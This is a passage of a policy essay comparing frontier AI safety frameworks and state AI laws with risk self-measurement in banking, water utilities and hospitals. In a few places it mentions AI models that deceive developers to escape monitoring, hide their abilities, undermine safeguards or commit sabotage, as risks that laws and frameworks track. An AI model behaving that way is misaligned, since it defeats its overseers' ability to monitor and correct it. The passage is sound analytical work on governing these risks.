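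Other critics think that the leading companies want strict rules for the reason Stigler gave. Karpf argues that Amodei has consistently asked only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, because it would require every company to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a new competitor would have to hire. OpenAI is aware of the accusation, and its *Blueprint for a Federal Framework* asks for rules that reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

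The two charges predict different behaviour, though critics often treat the evidence for them as the same. A company that wants weak rules would be expected to ask in private for shorter risk lists, optional duties and later deadlines, whatever it says in public. A company that wants to burden rivals would be expected to ask for costs that are similar for firms of any size, such as licences and audits, and to oppose exemptions for small developers. SB 53 exempts developers with lower revenue from its main duties, so it does little to burden start-ups, though it could still hurt a large competitor with weaker safety practices. If leading companies lobbied to lower the revenue limit, that would strongly support the charge that they want to burden rivals.

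The effects should differ too. Weak rules would barely change the leaders' safety spending or release dates. Rules designed to burden rivals would lead smaller developers to leave the market or keep their models just below the compute threshold, and the leaders' market share would grow. A company may instead sincerely want protection from dangers it helped to create. The best sign of that would be support for a duty that burdens the company more than its competitors.

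Researchers could in principle obtain most of this evidence. They would need the dated drafts of each rule, the companies' private submissions and a record of who met whom before the first draft. In Europe, campaigners have already obtained some lobbying papers. Papers from companies that publicly supported the Code would be more revealing than Meta's, because Meta opposed it openly.

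## Harms that are hard to measure

A regulator that ranks risks has to put them all on one scale, usually the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of a $50 million fire then counts the same as a 10% chance of a $5 million flood. This works because both losses are in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for humiliation, unfair treatment or a gradual loss of trust in public institutions. An official scoring such harms can leave them out, which counts them as zero, or use a proxy such as the number of complaints. Complaints are a poor proxy for unfair treatment because many people never learn why a system turned them down.

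Honest people can build this bias into a risk definition without any lobbying from industry. *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, explains why officials accept it. French state engineers had enough prestige to rely on their own judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and levees against railways, electricity companies and rival agencies, so it developed strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. Porter concluded that officials turn to numbers most when outsiders distrust them, because quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An AI company that wants to release a model over its critics' objections has a similar reason to prefer a test score to its own judgement.

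### Arsenic in drinking water

The best-known critique of this habit in environmental policy is *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), by the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling. They argued, using arsenic as one example, that cost-benefit analysis undervalues whatever has no price, discounts harms far in the future, and hides moral choices inside technical ones.

In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It expected the new limit to prevent 21 to 30 deaths a year from bladder and lung cancer, and 16 to 26 non-fatal cases. It valued each death at $6.1 million and each non-fatal case at $607,000:

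yearly benefit = (deaths avoided × $6.1 million) + (non-fatal cases avoided × $607,000)

The agency valued the arsenic rule's benefits at about $140 million to $198 million a year, against costs of about $180 million to $206 million. The rule looked like a bad bargain on these figures, but they left out skin and kidney cancers, heart disease, diabetes and other illnesses that the agency linked to arsenic but could not quantify. The figure for non-fatal cancers was also weak, because the agency had no estimate of what people would pay to avoid bladder cancer and used one for chronic bronchitis instead.

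The agency adopted the limit anyway, because the law let it weigh benefits that it could not quantify. Although the missing numbers made the rule easier to attack, the next administration kept it after suspending it for review. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can fairly say that the method allows for judgement. In *Regulation and risk*, Haines writes that they accept political priorities as legitimate but want a calculation to inform them. She observes that the long dispute over pricing a human life is largely about whether such calculations reveal or hide social and political concerns.

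### Care outside the targets

Measurement can also change how people behave. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's measured is what matters* (2006) examines this effect in the targets the government set for the English health service between 2001 and 2005. Officials gave hospitals and ambulance services public star ratings, based largely on targets such as waiting times, and managers who failed could lose their jobs.

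Care improved where it was measured. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Some of the other reported improvements were less real. Some ambulance services altered their records so that response times fell just inside the eight-minute target, and some ambulances waited outside hospitals until staff were confident of seeing the patient within four hours.

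The worst case was an eye hospital in Bristol that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Bevan and Hood could not tell whether such losses outweighed the gains, because nobody had systematically measured the care outside the targets.

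These were performance targets rather than risk scores, but the same thing could happen inside an AI company, because safety staff have limited time and managers can see whether they have tested for the dangers the company's framework names. No public study has compared AI companies' work on listed and unlisted harms, so the Bristol pattern is a reason to look for the problem in AI but does not show that it exists there.

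### What risk regulation brings with it

Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that lawmakers who treat AI harms as risks also import "policy baggage", the tools and problems of risk regulation in other fields. One problem is that regulators prefer to address harms they can quantify. She cites the American nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify them. Regulators also usually assume that a technology will be used and try to fix its problems, when sometimes it would be better not to use it.

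A number can also conceal a policy decision. To set safe levels of cancer-causing chemicals in food, American officials took results from animal studies and applied a safety factor of one hundred for humans. The factor came largely from the officials' own intuition, though it looked scientific. Kaminski expects the same problem when AI developers try to measure "fairness". Some lawyers think fairness means treating everyone identically, while others think it means correcting for existing disadvantage. An engineer who selects a fairness metric takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing.

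Risk assessment also adds harms up across a population, so large benefits to many people can outweigh severe harm to a few. Kaminski still thinks risk assessment may be a good enough fit for AI if lawmakers correct for its blind spots.

One reply is that risk regulation does not have to address every harm. A government can ban a practice without calculating its expected cost, give people a right to challenge decisions about them, and let victims sue. Kaminski herself lists bans, liability and conditional licences (permission to sell a product only while it meets set conditions) among the tools that AI laws neglect.

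Liability is the weakest of these for harms that are hard to measure. American courts have difficulty with injuries that are small, cumulative, not physical or hard to trace to a cause. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims over those false alerts only from the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another business, because it found that the others had suffered no concrete harm. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability is also of limited value against many of the most significant AI risks, partly because of how insurers deal with them.

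According to the New York State Senate text, the RAISE Act does not limit anyone's rights under existing law, so a victim of discrimination can still use civil rights law. But the Act does little to strengthen those protections, and it creates no new right for private individuals to sue.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended now define catastrophic risk in the same words. Besides the limits already described (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident), the model must do one of three kinds of thing:

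- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Damage to intangible property counts, so the theft of valuable data could qualify, although New York's law excludes any fall in the value of shares. Neither state's law puts a value on lost privacy or trust.

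The thresholds are political choices. Analyses of SB 53 for the California State Assembly give the threshold as more than 100 people in an early draft and more than 50 in a later one. New York made the same change through amendments the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The first version of its law covered harm to 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

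Because the thresholds for people and property are alternatives, they imply an exchange rate between the two. One billion dollars for 50 people is $20 million a person, while the earlier threshold of 100 people implied $10 million. Legislators may never have thought of it this way, but when they halved the casualty threshold and left the property threshold unchanged, they doubled the implied value of a casualty without anyone having to justify the new figure.

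Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, used similar numbers, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that such figures lacked a rigorous justification, and that a company could argue for a higher one to avoid stricter safeguards. She also criticised the requirement that a model cause the catastrophe "directly", which left out slower routes such as misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions. The newer state laws partly answer her second objection by requiring only that a model "materially contribute", but they also require a single incident.

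That requirement can exclude large combined losses. Suppose AI models acting without supervision steal $5 million in each of 1,000 separate incidents. The total loss is $5 billion, five times the legal threshold, but no incident meets the definition because each reaches only 0.5% of the threshold.

Neither law defines "incident", so a court might treat 1,000 thefts by one runaway program as a single event, but it could hardly do so if the thefts involved unrelated users and models. New York could settle this by regulation, since its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Losses from unrelated thefts are easy to count, but they fall outside the definition because they happen separately. Ordinary laws against theft still apply to them.

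California's narrow scope was deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53, expressly left out effects on jobs and the environment. It also advised lawmakers to make thresholds adaptable and to replace the metrics where necessary. The AGORA text of SB 53 only partly follows this advice. It requires a yearly review of which models and developers the law covers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office may recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

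### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. The new version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria or its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems related to persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole.

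Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company still addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures deal with how people use a released model, but they do not make release depend on how persuasive the model is.

Experts disagreed about the update overall, and Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer risk categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society had to respond to persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the old framework's highest threshold, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could quickly do severe harm, for instance by persuading people who control weapons or laboratories.

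Difficulty of measurement does not fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI had already tested its o1 model for persuasion in 2024 and rated the risk "medium". It also kept a lower tier, called Research Categories, for several dangers it could not yet measure well, but did not put persuasion there. It placed nuclear weapons in that tier partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings.

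The April 2025 version remained in use well into 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the existing framework when it announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. European rules have meanwhile brought part of the subject back, because OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess harmful manipulation.

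### Fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does far more than the American laws to address harms that can't be measured in money. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Regulators can enforce these bans without estimating the cost of the harm to people's dignity.

The 2024 text requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Public bodies and some private firms, such as those that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the effect on rights before first using one of these systems. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, with no minimum number of victims. People can also complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision.

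But the Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds". Kaminski, writing about the draft, doubted that anyone could apply such a test to dignity or autonomy. Fairness is also hard to test, because two reasonable metrics can conflict.

Suppose a hiring system screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups it passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, so its error rates are equal. In group A it passes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, so 80% of those who pass are qualified. In group B it passes 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people, so only 50% are. A provider could report the equal error rates as proof of fairness. A critic could use the gap between 80% and 50%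 to show that a pass means less for group B, and more data would not settle which comparison matters.

The EU's revised product liability directive of 2024 covers software, but under its recitals, discrimination and privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability, so victims have to seek compensation under other laws. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or later, so it is too early to know whether companies will take rights seriously or reduce them to a convenient metric.

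### Loss of control has no record either

If companies and legislators ignored every risk they could not quantify, loss of control over AI would be among the first they dropped. There is no series of past catastrophes from which to estimate its probability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face as evidence of growing risk, but a few such warning signs are not enough to establish how likely loss of control is.

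Much of OpenAI's framework concerns the loss of human control over AI. The company tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could threaten that control, and four of its five Research Categories cover models that act autonomously, hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. SB 53 goes further in one respect, by requiring a developer to report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt.

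The space a document gives to a harm can overstate the attention that harm receives. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that, of the three tracked categories, only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Still, the simple argument that hard-to-measure harms are neglected fails here. Comparing several harms suggests a better version of that argument.

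| Harm | Easy to count? | Single triggering event? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Deaths yes, odds no | Yes | Tracked by OpenAI and covered by SB 53 |
| Loss of control | No | Usually | Partly tracked by OpenAI and covered by SB 53 |
| 1,000 unrelated thefts of $5 million | Yes | No | Outside SB 53's definition |
| Biased hiring | Partly | No | Outside SB 53, but high-risk under the EU AI Act |
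| Mass political persuasion | Ability yes, harm hardly | No | Dropped by OpenAI and outside SB 53 |

In the American law and OpenAI's framework, whether a harm has a triggering event predicts its treatment better than how easy it is to count. Haines offers a reason from older fields of regulation: people grasp the size of a disaster more readily than its probability, so regulation tends to focus on severe events even when they are unlikely. For example, governments tightened airport security after 2001 without a reliable estimate of the odds of another attack.

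A reasonable argument for this preference is that a company needs a definite point at which to stop a release, and that slow harms leave time to notice and respond. The argument is weaker if nobody monitors slow harms, because they can become irreversible before anyone has measured them. OpenAI's criteria would in principle cover such a harm as "irremediable", but someone would first have to show that it could not be remedied.

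A competing explanation is that frontier rules focus on new dangers, whereas discrimination and propaganda are old. Emotional dependence on chatbots helps distinguish between the two explanations because it is fairly new but develops gradually. OpenAI studies how its models affect emotional well-being, but it does so outside the framework that governs release.

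## Firms that measure their own risk

Once a harm is on the list, someone has to measure it. In many regimes the firm does this itself because it has the data and the specialists. But the firm also bears the costs of a high risk estimate, which gives it a reason to understate the risk.

Suppose a bank could defend any figure between 1% and 2% for the chance that a borrower will default within a year. A higher figure requires the bank to hold more capital, which costs it money. The supervisor has hundreds of such estimates to check and has never met the borrower, so it can't easily show that 1% is wrong. If managers ask analysts to recheck estimates of 2% but not estimates of 1%, the bank's estimates will eventually settle near the bottom of the defensible range, even if nobody lies.

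This drift depends on every step. There would be little reason to expect it if a high estimate cost the firm nothing, or if the supervisor could easily repeat the measurement. The best test is therefore to compare estimates for which a high figure costs a firm money with estimates by the same firm for which it does not.

### German banks with two kinds of loan

Germany accidentally created almost exactly this comparison when it introduced Basel II in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 banks, 45 of which chose to base their capital requirements on their own risk models. These banks had to move their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model, which took years. In the meantime, they estimated default probabilities for loans under both systems, but the estimates affected capital requirements only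 for the portfolios they had already moved. A fixed rule set the requirements for the rest.

| Average, 2008–2012 | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults by about a third when the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them when it did not. Because the two groups of borrowers might have differed, Behn and colleagues also compared loans to firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each system. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it determined capital.

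The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew their reports understated the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

Banks also understated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Under the Basel formula, slightly lowering a very low estimate of default probability saves more capital than lowering a high one by the same amount. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same firm than banks with more. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part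 of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The gap was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans from the year before, so the banks did not simply cut their old estimates, which supervisors would have noticed. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks stopped recording unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's management, though they stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. Interest rates count against a more innocent explanation they consider, which is that the bank with the most optimistic model of a firm tends to win its business. That would make the estimates on record too low even if no bank had shaded its figures, but a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less interest, and these banks charged more.

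Supervisors had approved all the models. The models ranked borrowers by risk of default even better than those for the other loans did, and their only flaw was that their estimates were too low overall. A technical review that checks whether a model ranks borrowers sensibly could therefore pass a model that understates the risk of all of them.

The same pattern appears outside Germany. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries and found that the risk they reported fell once supervisors let them use their own models. For the average bank, the fall was equivalent to a 0.64 percentage point rise in its capital ratio. It was larger at weakly capitalised banks, and in countries where supervisors had to oversee many banks that used their own models. Among banks that later failed, those outside the new system reported rising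 risk before the failure, while weakly capitalised ones inside it reported falling risk.

American data allow a closer comparison because several banks often share one large loan, and each must estimate the same borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks and found that their estimates differed widely, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement is therefore ordinary inconsistency, and the incentive to report low risk affects some banks greatly but others hardly at all.

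### The capital floor

The Basel Committee's main fix, agreed in 2017, lets banks keep using their own models but limits how far the models can lower their capital requirements. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the standard weights, and the figure it uses may not be below 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard calculation requires €100 million of capital and the bank's models give €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. If the models give €80 million, it must hold €80 million.

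The German figures give a rough idea of how much the floor would have helped. On about €1,003 billion of unsecured lending, the banks' estimates implied €45.6 billion of capital, while actual defaults implied €80.3 billion. Basel II's standard weight of 100% would have required 8% of the total, or about €80.2 billion, so a floor of 72.5% would have been €58.2 billion. If all these loans had belonged to one bank, the floor would have closed a little over a third of the €34.7 billion gap.

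The standard rule would have come close to the right total, though partly by luck. It would have required €8 of capital for every €100 lent, while actual defaults implied €6.10 for the loans with the lowest estimates and €14.30 for those with the highest. A crude measure may still be safer than a refined one if firms can influence only the refined one. In *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, a companion paper on the same crisis, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2020) found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets predicted bank failures more reliably than a risk-weighted ratio when the danger of a crisis was high.

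The floor also has drawbacks. A bank with truly safe loans has to hold capital against risk it does not run, which gives it a reason to look for riskier borrowers. And a bank whose models put it above the 72.5% floor still profits from lowering its estimates until it reaches the floor.

Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Union introduced it in January 2025 at 50%. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with relief for some loans until the end of 2032. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to 1 January 2027, with the full level due in 2030. The United States has had a stricter rule since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which makes the standard calculation a minimum for large banks, effectively a floor of 100%. In 2023, American regulators proposed adding the 72.5% floor, but they dropped that version of their plan after banks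 opposed it.

### Sewage samples at Southern Water

A firm can be honestly optimistic when it estimates a default probability, because the estimate depends on judgement. It can also influence a measurement that leaves no room for optimism, such as the amount of pollution in a sample of treated sewage, if it controls what goes into the sample.

Until about 2010, public inspectors in England took the samples that decided whether a sewage works met its permit. The Environment Agency then handed routine sampling to the water companies, set rules about timing and laboratories, and continued to audit the companies. This arrangement, called operator self-monitoring, put the cost on the polluter and freed inspectors for other work, which suited regulatory policy after Hampton's report.

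In 2019 Ofwat, the economic regulator, concluded that Southern Water, which treats sewage along much of England's south-east coast, had misreported the performance of its treatment works between 2010 and 2017. When a sample was due, staff would hold back wastewater or take it away by tanker so that nothing flowed past the sampling point. No sample could then be taken, so no failure was recorded. The company agreed to a package worth £126 million, nearly all of it in rebates to customers.

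The better-known penalty came in July 2021, when a judge at Canterbury Crown Court fined Southern Water £90 million. The company had admitted thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015, which put at least 16 billion litres of untreated sewage into rivers and coastal waters, and the judge found that it had acted deliberately. The fine was for the pollution, not the missing samples, so it is not direct proof that self-monitoring caused the discharges. But during those years the public body responsible for rivers was relying on samples that the company had arranged.

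The Independent Water Commission, led by Jon Cunliffe, reviewed the water industry in 2025 and recommended strengthening self-monitoring through automatic instruments, public data and third-party checks. In July 2025 the government announced that it would end operator self-monitoring and replace it with "open monitoring", and it kept that aim in its January 2026 white paper. The two positions differ less than their wording suggests, because both depend on continuous instruments whose readings the public can see. Continuous monitoring leaves a company much less discretion than sampling visits on known days.

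### Hospitals that declared themselves compliant

From 2005, the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of English hospitals, asked every hospital trust to declare each year whether it met a set of core standards. The Commission compared the declarations with other data and inspected a minority of trusts.

At Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, staff left patients in soiled sheets and without help to eat or drink, and receptionists assessed people arriving at the emergency department. The trust's declarations to the regulator gave little sign of this. Robert Francis, who led a public inquiry that reported in 2013, criticised the regulator for depending on what trusts said about themselves.

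The trust had a motive to look good because it was seeking foundation status, which gives a hospital more financial independence. But Francis also described a board that did not listen to patients or staff and did not know how bad the wards were. The banks appear to have known more than they reported. Mid Staffordshire's managers, however, could sign a declaration with some sincerity because they had not checked conditions on the wards, a failure that penalties for lying do little to prevent.

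Unusually high death rates eventually led the Healthcare Commission to open an investigation in 2008, and its report the next year made the failures public. Hospitals compile death records for other reasons, so the trust had not prepared them to reassure a regulator. German banks likewise had other reasons for setting the interest rates they charged. After the inquiry, the Commission's successor relied more on large teams of specialist inspectors, and Parliament made it an offence for a care provider to supply certain false or misleading information.

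### What a developer decides when it tests a model

AI companies have even more freedom than banks, because no committee prescribes what they must estimate. A company that tests its model for a dangerous ability decides which tasks to use, how hard to try to draw the ability out, when to stop, and how to interpret an unclear result.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's framework specified some of its tests in advance. The company then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons, but the change also lets the company choose its tests when it already knows something about the model.

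The effort put into a test can change its result dramatically. Suppose a model completes a task in 10% of attempts. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the best, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Both figures are reported honestly, and a threshold of 50% would fall between them. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the framework and admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

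The same review shows that more time can improve a test. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their methods, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Choosing when to stop testing can also introduce a bias, like that of the bank manager who queries only the high estimates. A team that repeats a test after an alarming score but immediately accepts a reassuring one will tend to end up with reassuring scores.

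Firms have the most discretion when they interpret the evidence. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its framework in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Under the new version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the framework, normally have the final say on what such evidence means.

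### A reason not to declare

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework from inside the company, gives the clearest account of the incentive in a personal post explaining his reasons, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He was concerned with two high thresholds in the earlier version. A model would cross the first, CBRN-4, if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the second, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI development.

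People generally understood the old framework to require protection against state-backed attackers at these levels. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as severely. He thought that declaring a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company" and would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

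Karnofsky wrote in his own name, and Anthropic's official announcement gave other reasons for the rewrite: the ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, nevertheless lists the perverse incentive among the justifications for the change. Karnofsky's admission of such pressure deserves to be taken seriously because he is an insider, but he was also arguing for looser commitments, and the pressure was part of his case.

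A lower threshold, AI R&D-4, caused more immediate trouble. It covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. For such a model, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

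Two weeks later, Anthropic's new framework dropped AI R&D-4. A model meets the replacement threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The timing could look suspicious, because the company's models were approaching the old threshold. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without waiting for the model to reach that threshold. The new framework also requires regular risk reports that cover sabotage, although Williams and Freund point out that the company no longer commits to making the full case that AI R&D-4 would have required.

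Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences of a bad finding for the company that reports it. He expects Anthropic's risk reports to be more honest now that such a finding no longer commits the company to a pause. The German study supports half of this argument, since banks did not understate the risk of loans when their estimates had no effect on capital requirements. But a fixed rule still required banks to hold capital against those loans. If a company removes the consequence of a finding without replacing it, it may measure a danger accurately and still have no obligation to reduce it.

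### Thresholds declared early

If the incentive always won, no company would announce a costly threshold before it had to. At least three announcements count against that prediction.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards were a real burden because staff had to build filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption.

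OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks, as having reached the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In the third case, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

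The first two cases are limited evidence because the safeguards were achievable in both. Anthropic says it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and OpenAI had safeguards ready when it released its agent. Karnofsky, by contrast, felt the pressure over thresholds whose safeguards nobody knew how to build. This evidence better fits a narrower prediction, that companies will declare a threshold early when they can readily provide the required safeguards and will be most tempted to wait when they cannot. The Astra announcement fits this prediction less well, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development.

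The burden of proof also mattered, because Anthropic's rule in 2025 required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold. An unclear result therefore counted in favour of more safeguards. If safeguards had applied only after the company proved a model dangerous, the same evidence would not have triggered them.

Like firms under other risk-based regulation, AI companies measure their own risk and have an incentive to understate it. A senior insider has described the pressure to do so. AI companies are therefore exposed to the same weakness, although there is no documented case of one understating a model's abilities to avoid a threshold.

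Such a case would be difficult to document. Researchers can check banks' estimates against later defaults, but a capability that testers missed may never become publicly known. Researchers would need AI's equivalent of the interest rates, which is evidence that a company produces for its own purposes. They could compare what a company tells customers about a model's skill in biology with what it tells the public about the model's danger. They could also check how much research the company gives to a model that it says cannot replace a junior researcher. A mismatch would not prove bad faith, since a useful model can still fall short of a threshold, but it would be a reason to investigate further.

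### A floor for AI safeguards

The AI counterpart of the capital floor would be minimum safeguards that apply whatever a company's own tests show. Anthropic comes close to this in the February 2026 version of its framework, where it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. But those protections still depend on Anthropic finding that a model has reached a threshold, and Anthropic can rewrite the promise.

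A true floor needs a trigger that the company can't adjust. For banks, that trigger is the standard calculation. The closest equivalent in AI law is the compute threshold, which is crude but comparatively easy to check. California and New York use compute thresholds but don't require any particular safeguards for models above them. A legislature could require every model above a certain amount of training compute to have both filters against help with biological weapons and a basic level of protection for its weights. A company that wanted an exemption would have to convince the regulator that its model didn't need these safeguards.

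A legal minimum for safeguards would have some of the same drawbacks as the minimum in banking. Harmless models would carry safeguards they did not need, some of which would block legitimate questions from biologists, while a developer that trained a dangerous model with little compute would escape the requirement. Companies might also treat the minimum as sufficient and test less carefully. Safeguards, unlike capital, have no common unit, so legislators could not set the minimum at 72.5% of a standard amount. They would have to list the required safeguards and keep the list up to date.

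A minimum standard is also limited to safeguards that companies can provide. Several companies already use filters against misuse by novices. But protection against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible", according to a study by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites. A legislature that required such protection for the most capable models would in effect ban them.

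## Outside auditors and evaluators who depend on the firm

If a firm has reasons to understate its own risk, an outside assessor (an auditor, certifier or evaluator whom the firm does not employ) can measure it instead. The assessor gains nothing directly from a low figure, but the firm may still choose or pay the assessor, decide what they see, or control what they publish.

Suppose a factory pays an auditor $1,000 a year. Measuring properly costs the auditor $700, while copying last year's figures costs $100. An honest auditor earns $300 and may lose the client after an unfavorable report. A careless one earns $900, keeps the client, and can cut the price until the honest auditor has no customers left.

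The usual reply is that assessors have a reputation to protect, because their approval is worth money only while people trust it. This argument holds if outsiders can discover bad assessments fairly quickly. Credit rating agencies relied on it for decades.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the grades, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While investors still paid Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once it charged issuers, the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it high fees or had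 weaker credit quality.

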